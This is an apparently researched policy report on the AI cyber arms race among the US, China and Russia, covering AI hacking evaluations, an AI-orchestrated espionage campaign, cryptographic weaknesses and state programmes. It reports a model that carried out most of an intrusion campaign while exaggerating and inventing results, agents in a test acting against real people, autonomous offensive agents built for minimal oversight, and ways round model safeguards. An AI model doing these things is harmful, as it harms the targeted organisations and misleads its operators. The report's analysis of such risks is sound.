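# The AI cyber arms race between great powers and the risk of disasters that are hard to contain

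## What is a cyber arms race, and what makes a cyber disaster hard to contain?

A cyber arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their ability to carry out offensive cyber operations against one another, each partly because the others are doing so. An offensive cyber operation means breaking into a computer system without permission to spy on it, keep access for later, or disrupt or disable it. The great powers in this contest are the United States, China and Russia. Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently sped it up. According to *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 study by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, AI tools can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, though the same tools can also strengthen software on a large scale. The study puts the American lead over China in AI at only months.

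Most cyber operations do limited damage, and most only steal information. This report is concerned with a rarer event, the hard-to-contain disaster. This is an operation that does large harm, which whoever launched it cannot call off and others cannot stop before it spreads across many organisations or borders.

### The vocabulary of a break-in

The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014), a primer for policymakers, compares a computer break-in to breaking into a filing cabinet. Suppose the cabinet's lock is easy to pick. The weak lock is like a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The pick is like an exploit, a working means of using the vulnerability. If the manufacturer learns of the weakness and sends out a better lock, the new lock is like a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability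 but protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the manufacturer does not yet know about, so no patch exists and even careful users are exposed.

The intruder also has to reach the cabinet. A cabinet in a Washington office is easier to reach than one on the International Space Station, just as a public website is far easier to reach than the electronics of a fighter plane. The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as copying the papers, swapping some pages or pouring ink over everything.

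A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human help. It is as if the same lock secured cabinets in a million offices, and a burglar who opened one could make a copy of himself to do the same next door. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps by using computer tools itself. It is more like a hired burglar who is told which papers to get and works out how, trying the window if the door holds. A traditional worm repeats what its author wrote, whereas an agent picks its next step based on what it finds, and its operator may not have foreseen that step. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report, says agents acting without oversight rank very high among Beijing's worries.

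### Spying, pre-positioning and disruption

A state can spy on a rival by copying its data, disrupt it by making the data unusable, or pre-position by gaining hidden access to its systems in peacetime for possible use in a conflict.

All three begin with the same intrusion because all three need a vulnerability and a way to reach it. According to the National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, the payload is the only technical difference between an operation that steals data and one that destroys it. An intruder who keeps a connection to the planted software can update the payload remotely, so access used for spying can later be used for disruption. A victim who discovers the intrusion early may have no good way to tell whether it will be used for spying or disruption.

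The 2007 attacks on Estonia are a partial exception. Attackers knocked government, media and bank websites offline by flooding them with junk requests, which does not require breaking into the target. But the requests came from computers that someone had already broken into, in the United States, Europe, Canada, Brazil, Vietnam and elsewhere.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group active since mid-2021, shows how hard the sorting is in practice. It has entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and telecommunications operators, among others. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was seeking the ability to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, jointly judge with high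 confidence that the group is pre-positioning itself to disrupt the equipment that these networks control. A notice from TSA (2024), the transport security agency, describes a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards pre-positioning. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) puts the number of infiltrated infrastructure networks in the hundreds.

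However, investigators can observe only the access. They infer its purpose, mainly from the fact that a water utility holds little worth stealing. The inference is reasonable, but it comes from the targeted government. Bamber and Shelley call the same case a long-running espionage campaign that included data theft, so the campaign evidently had both purposes.

### When a build-up becomes a race

In *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, Craig and Valeriano (2016) tried to define an arms race in a way that could be tested against evidence. They start from the strategist Colin Gray's 1971 description of two or more parties that see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their armaments rapidly, and shape their forces according to what the others have done, are doing and may do next. They take two criteria from this, that both states are building up quickly and that they are doing so in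 competition with each other. This excludes a state that spends heavily for reasons of its own, as well as two enemies whose budgets grow at the usual rate.

By one common rule, a conventional military build-up is rapid if spending or personnel grows by 8 per cent a year for three years running. Cyber figures are too patchy for that test, so Craig and Valeriano compared cyber budgets with the larger budgets they were part of. The budget of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, and more than doubled in the last of those years, while overall American defence spending was falling. Iran's cyber security budget went from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015.

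Craig and Valeriano trace the competition through a sequence of reactions. In June 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel and that wrecked about a fifth of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran set up a new cyber council in 2012. In August of that year, an attack that Craig and Valeriano attribute to Iran deleted data from around 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. American officials began to describe Iran as a growing cyber threat, and the steepest American increases followed.

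This account is plausible, but Craig and Valeriano acknowledge that they cannot prove the causal part. Russia and China may have driven American spending as much as Iran did, or more. The data on their other pair of rivals, North and South Korea, are weaker. The headcounts of hackers come largely from defectors, and online shopping would have increased the South's count of secure web servers anyway. They present the work as an exploration of whether the concept of a cyber arms race is usable. It seems to be, but neither of their cases involves two rival great powers.

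Their method can also miss a race in quality, which scholars distinguish from a race in numbers. Craig and Valeriano themselves note that better weapons need not show up as higher spending. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2016 because competition over AI is largely about quality. If a new model lets fifty people do the work of five hundred, the gain will not appear in payroll or headcount.

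### How code differs from missiles

Craig and Valeriano counted money and staff because nobody outside a government can count the weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not an exploit on a disk, and states try to keep even the subject secret. Lin (2017) reports a recollection by Michael Hayden, former director of both the NSA and the CIA, that the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was itself classified in the early 2000s. As a result, researchers find it extremely hard to gather data on what states do in cyberspace, let alone why, a complaint Akdağ makes about the whole field in *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony*.

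Even with full access to the disk, it is unclear what to count. A single exploit may work on every machine that has the flaw, or on none of them once they are patched. Making a thousand copies also costs little more than making one. According to the National Academies, the largest cost of a conventional weapon is procurement, while the largest cost of a cyber weapon is research. A missile also destroys itself on arrival, whereas code can leave a copy with the victim, who may study and reuse it.

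Using a cyber weapon also risks revealing the flaw it depends on, and once defenders have patched that flaw, no copy of the weapon works against them. Some cyber weapons work only once or a few times. A cyber arsenal therefore needs constant replenishing, and a state cannot safely assume that its rival's stock is the same size as last year. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyber weapons favours great powers and may explain why states use them so much less than spying tools. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) count these differences from other weapons among the obstacles to international regulation.

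### Four tests of containment

Four separate tests, rather than size alone, determine whether a cyberattack is hard to contain. An attack can meet some of them without meeting the others.

The first is whether it spreads beyond its target, as NotPetya did in 2017 when a Russian attack on Ukraine reached companies around the world. This can happen because many countries buy their systems from the same vendors, and armed forces share networks with civilians. The National Research Council singles out zero-days in widely used software that is switched on by default and reachable remotely, since an intruder could use one in many places almost at once. Even if the code doesn't spread, the harm can reach everything that relies on the affected machine. The National Academies consider these indirect effects almost always more consequential than the direct ones, and often impossible to predict reliably.

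An attack meets the test of recall if the person who launched it cannot call it off. The flood against Estonia did not meet this test, because it ended when the attackers stopped, and Estonian defences had little to do with it. The worm that Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988 did meet it, because he tried to stop the worm and could not. He had released it to demonstrate how weak network security was. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he meant it to spread unnoticed and built in a limit on its copying, but misjudged how often it would reach machines it had already infected. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard then sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the instructions arrived too late. The court attributed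 the delay to a clogged network. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, an administrator had shut down a gateway to slow the worm, which also held up the instructions for about two days.

Repair can contain a cyber disaster only if defenders can patch, clean and restore systems faster than the damage spreads. Administrators may delay installing a patch they know about because it can break a program the organisation depends on, and intruders exploit the delay. But much cyber damage, unlike bomb damage, can be reversed, often quickly. An essay in War on the Rocks, drawing on research with the computer scientist Tyler Moore into the aftermath of major incidents, suggests that fears of unintended consequences may be exaggerated and the effects temporary. This is a fair point about wiped disks and stalled websites. It applies less to attacks on computers that control generators or centrifuges,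 because restoring the software does not repair physical damage to the machine.

Last, an attack may draw in other states. They may suffer the damage, as Saudi Arabia did in what looks like a dispute between Iran and the United States, or the attack may pass through computers in their territory. They may also be wrongly blamed. Attribution, working out who carried out an operation and on whose orders, is so difficult that the National Academies consider cyberattacks well suited to provoking a conflict between two other parties. Patching software would not resolve such a conflict. Even an intrusion that stayed within one network and was easy to repair could set off a crisis between governments.

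The theft from the American retailer Target in late 2013 was severe but met none of the four conditions. Thieves took the personal information of between 70 and 110 million people. Target reported a 46 per cent fall in quarterly income and $61 million in expenses from the breach, and financial institutions spent another $200 million replacing cards. But the intrusion did not spread through the banks' systems, the thieves could have stopped at any time, new cards made the stolen numbers useless, and no government treated the theft as an act by another government.

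### From rivalry to disaster

The worry about a great-power cyber arms race is that rivalry drives states to build capabilities that can then cause a disaster. Each state sees the others arming and fears falling behind, which theorists call the security dilemma. States respond by gaining access to more foreign networks, keeping more zero-days secret for later use instead of reporting them to be fixed, and handing more of the work to AI agents. These capabilities can lead to disaster in three ways. The first is accident, when an operation does more than its planners intended or an agent takes a step that nobody ordered. The second is escape, when a tool leaves its owner's control because someone steals it or a victim copies it. The third is escalation, when a government answers an intrusion with something worse, whether or not it has read the intrusion correctly.

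Each step from an arms race to a disaster that is hard to contain needs its own evidence. A state can compete intensely without ever building anything that spreads, and Robert Morris lost control of his 1988 worm even though he had no rival.

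## What can AI systems now do in a cyberattack?

The best AI models can now break into a simulated company network with strong security controls within hours, without human help. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest practice network it had built. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in model usage. However, nobody was guarding the network, and the model ran without the safeguards that limit the public version.

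A year earlier, the most striking public evidence of what AI could do in a cyberattack was a spying campaign in which an AI model carried out most of the operation but sometimes made things up.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, noticed someone using its coding tool to hack other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but gives no evidence for this. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions.

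Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from looking around to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours going through a victim's databases, and the human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The group mainly gained skilled labour from Claude, since it built little new software for breaking in and mostly had Claude run security tools that anyone can download.

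The 80 to 90 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the number and pace of requests, which reached several per second at the peak. The company can see only what happens on Claude, so the figure would not count any hours the group spent planning or working with other tools. Outside security specialists were sceptical, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

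Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented results, such as by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its output, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some intrusions still succeeded, and the group seems to have passed some of its access on to other teams for longer-term use.

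### Mythos Preview and the simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered first to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI tested the model with capture-the-flag tasks and with a simulated attack on a whole network.

In a capture-the-flag task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each task tests a narrow skill in isolation. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

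A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who is good at each step may still lose track of the overall attack. To measure this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

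The Last Ones contains a route that its builders planted. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Other models soon caught up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees this skill increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a country that pursues the best general-purpose AI will also get AI that is capable of hacking, even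 if it did not set out to, though it can still decide who gets to use that ability.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task that models can complete. It assigns each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks the time a human expert would need. These times come from timed attempts by experts for over a third of the tasks, and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the limit was 16 minutes.

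In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Results from METR, a non-profit that does similar measurements for software engineering, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trend lines by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI tightly limits how much text a model may read and write per task. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it makes the results understate what the models can do.

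The exact doubling time deserves little weight because AISI fitted the curve to few models and has few human timings for the longest tasks. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Later results look more like a faster trend, though they come from a different test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown.

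### Zero Energy

The network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in November is called Zero Energy. It imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it, with the security firm SpecterOps and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a route that AISI had not intended.

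AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra, the older model, completed 11 runs, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though it might have done better with more time or different instructions. The record of five hours and $50 was not typical. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

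AISI was also surprised that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Improvised methods like these are harder for defenders to prepare for than known ones.

AISI made a mistake when setting up the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no passwords, but AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold. The mistake weakens the evidence that the Astra models could get in from outside much more than the evidence of what they can do once inside, where most of the work of an intrusion lies. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

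Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model has fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access after agents in a July test acted against real people. Thesis9 notes that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

OpenAI trains and filters its public models to refuse help with hacking, but AISI tested them without these safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals are a real obstacle for criminals who rent access to a model, but they would not stop a government that had trained a comparable model itself or stolen a copy.

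### Finding flaws and staying hidden

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating, according to OODA Loop. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, particularly the criterion about carrying out a new attack.

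The evidence on exploits is more mixed. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. But according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4 per cent on a harder test called ExploitGym. The gap may exist because the model's training data included discussions of the older flaws. Either way, the lower scores are probably a better guide to how it would do against current software. They are still high for an attacker who can try many targets and needs to succeed against only one.

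In tests by the security-testing firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. "Fully hardened" is a stricter description than the one AISI seems to apply to Zero Energy.

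The evasion score may be the most informative of these numbers, because AISI's published ranges don't test evasion. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and removing them. An agent that gets through such a network in 15 hours may or may not be conspicuous enough for a good security team to stop it in the first hour. In Irregular's tests, evasion barely improved between two models that performed very differently on Zero Energy.

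Chinese models are not far behind American ones on these tests. In July 2026 the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the range in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three newer ranges (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

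### Physical equipment and attacks in the wild

An attack on a power station or a water plant has to reach the computers that run the machinery and then make the machinery do something harmful. AISI tests models' ability to do this on a range called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

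That result removes one reason to feel safe, but it comes from a simulation without defenders. It does not show how real pumps or turbines would respond, how long the damage would last, or whether operators could take over by hand. Zero Energy simulates only an office network, so it does not answer these questions either. The evidence that AI can cause physical damage is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can break into company networks.

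Evidence from real attacks also lags behind the test results. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But by late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap, capable open models, and noted that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

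Most attackers that the NCSC can see are using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, and are not yet doing what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. This is somewhat reassuring about criminals, but less so about states, whose spies try hard to avoid detection. Even so, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after the Zero Energy tests, warns that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

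### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

These tests all concern mistakes in particular software or networks. A more general problem became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also provides digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the sender it names. Widely used methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve without the key. A method has a mathematical weakness if its problem is easier to solve than people thought. Every product that uses the method shares that weakness, however carefully its makers wrote the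 code.

In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not name the affected algorithms or describe how much easier an attack becomes. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

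Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery after the American National Security Agency (NSA) briefed it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, and the agency said it concerned algorithms now in use.

The American statements three days earlier had sounded more alarming, to varying degrees. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. The same day, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations in general to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) also quotes Matthew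 Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who more bluntly told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. Those methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

The urgency and the reassurance are compatible if the discoveries have narrowed the safety margin but don't yet give anyone a practical way to break in. Consistent with this, the Financial Times reported that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. But outsiders cannot check how much margin remains while the details stay secret.

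A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, which may be able to break today's encryption. Governments and businesses have been preparing to adopt it for years. The new American standards rely on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, but will now finish in the first half of 2027, moving critical systems first.

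Other organisations may take much longer. A vendor can patch a flaw in its own product, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that uses it, and often the systems they connect to. If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not only signatures, a state that has already copied a rival's encrypted messages could still try to read them after the rival switches methods.

Withholding the details delays others, but perhaps not for long. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, anyone with a capable enough model could find them independently, as two companies already have. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". In the meantime, the US government knows more about the weaknesses than China or Russia can learn from public statements, and the NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American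 ones.

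## What are the United States, China and Russia building?

The United States is developing AI agents to attack foreign networks with little human oversight, and the NSA has reportedly explored using Anthropic's Mythos models for the same purpose. China has covert access to American infrastructure, and Chinese law requires technology companies to report software flaws to the state within two days. Ukrainian investigators have found malware that queries a language model while it runs, and they link it to a Russian military hacking group.

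The evidence for these programmes is uneven. The American military publishes contract notices, its officials testify to Congress, and journalists obtain leaks. Much of what the public knows about Chinese and Russian programmes comes from the governments and companies that China and Russia have hacked. A longer list of American projects does not mean the United States is building more.

### The Army's agents

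ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command project, is an unusually well-documented attempt to build an AI hacking weapon. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on public records from the innovation centre that helps run the project. The records describe a tool that would move through computer systems on its own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". It "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

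That description could also fit a defensive tool that hunts for intruders in the Army's own networks, but documents obtained by Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, indicate that the project's main purpose is attack. In one, the Army tells potential contractors that the project is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently.

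The project is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals. Five were presented to the Army in early October 2026, and the Army picked one on 8 October without naming the company. Slides from June show a prototype planned for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. But there was still no contract in October, so the prototype is probably late.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger also runs an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. Still, the published requirements give some reason for concern, because operators may have no way to tell an agent to stop if it is working inside a network with no outside connection.

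Army Cyber Command already has another group of AI agents at work. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about a dozen people under a colonel. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force trains agents for jobs such as data engineer or network analyst and tests them in an isolated environment. It then lets them into the Army's own network, where people check their work and retrain them. The task force has planned an entire Cyber Protection Team, a type of defensive unit, made up of agents.

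Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He plans to loosen their restrictions step by step as they learn. He said the restrictions draw on what people have learned about defending and attacking networks, so the experience could carry over to offence. However, the work he described is mostly defensive, and his assurance covers only a few months of closely supervised use.

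### American doctrine

The United States was carrying out offensive hacking long before these agents existed. In 2013, The Washington Post reported that American agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. In a 2012 directive that was also leaked, the president ordered officials to list foreign targets for possible cyberattack.

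The US government is now more open about its intentions. In March 2026 the White House published a national cyber strategy that promised to use the full range of American cyber capabilities, including offensive ones, to weaken adversaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the seven-page document has six priorities, including promoting AI. The strategy also promises to "unleash" private companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks. In *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, the British defence think tank RUSI interprets the strategy as a major shift towards disrupting adversaries before they act.

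The seven-page US cyber strategy leaves out a great deal. Much of the plan for carrying it out is classified, according to *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also notes that it is currently illegal for companies to hack back at attackers.

The Pentagon has been writing its own cyber strategy, the first since 2023. In April Katie Sutton, its top cyber policy official, told Congress she expected it to be ready in the summer, The Record reported. In June she said it would set out a "very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force, according to Breaking Defense (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 September that sources expected publication as soon as the following week, and that officials had previewed an emphasis on offence, AI and closer ties with industry. There is no clear public sign that the strategy has been published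 since.

The Pentagon is also changing how it recruits and trains its hackers, under an overhaul called CYBERCOM 2.0. A public summary on the Senate Armed Services Committee's website calls it a "fundamental reimagining" of how the military builds its cyber forces.

### The NSA and Mythos

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep the company out of military systems. CISA, whose job is cyber defence, did not have access to the model.

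The label came out of a contract dispute. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". Neither restriction covers hacking foreign networks, which may explain how Anthropic could fight the Pentagon while working with the NSA.

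There is good evidence that the NSA used Mythos, but less evidence that it used the model for attack. In June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two of the sources thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA started with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, before it considered offence. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA used the model in a live operation.

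Another part of the government then cut off some of the NSA's access. On 12 June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, the restricted Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. Amazon had warned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on one anonymous source, that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5.

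Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. It also covers Senator Mark Warner's widely repeated claim that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been using Mythos in an authorised test of its internal networks. The correction rules out a rogue attack but does not establish how many systems the model got into.

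The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including some government agencies, on 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later it lifted all the controls. Whether the NSA regained access is not public. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that by August the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme.

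Meanwhile the rest of the Pentagon was moving away from Anthropic. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had completed about 90 per cent of its move to other companies' models on classified systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

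This history makes it hard to treat American companies' capabilities as the government's own. Within a few months, the NSA gained access to one of the best hacking models in the world, then lost some of that access because of a White House order. Meanwhile, the department it belongs to was trying to get rid of the model's supplier.

### China's access and its supply of flaws

China's best-known programme is the pre-positioning that American agencies attribute to Volt Typhoon. Ferren and colleagues say its purpose is to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war. They judge that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour, and that American offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without much reducing China's overall capacity.

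China denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon, and in 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a series of reports calling it an American fabrication. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The American officials present took the remarks as a warning about US support for Taiwan. If the report is right, it supports the American reading of Volt Typhoon's purpose, though it relies on one side's memory of ambiguous comments.

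A continuing campaign of this kind needs a supply of vulnerabilities, and a Chinese regulation may help provide it. Since September 2021, companies that make or sell network products in China have had to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The regulation also restricts researchers' freedom to publish details before a patch exists or to share them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. China says the purpose is to get flaws fixed.

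The regulation is public, but its use for hacking is an inference. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the industry ministry shares reports of flaws with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. That ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service and also runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days. Neither finding proves that a particular reported flaw was used in a particular attack, but the rule does give Chinese intelligence a chance to learn of flaws before most users can protect themselves.

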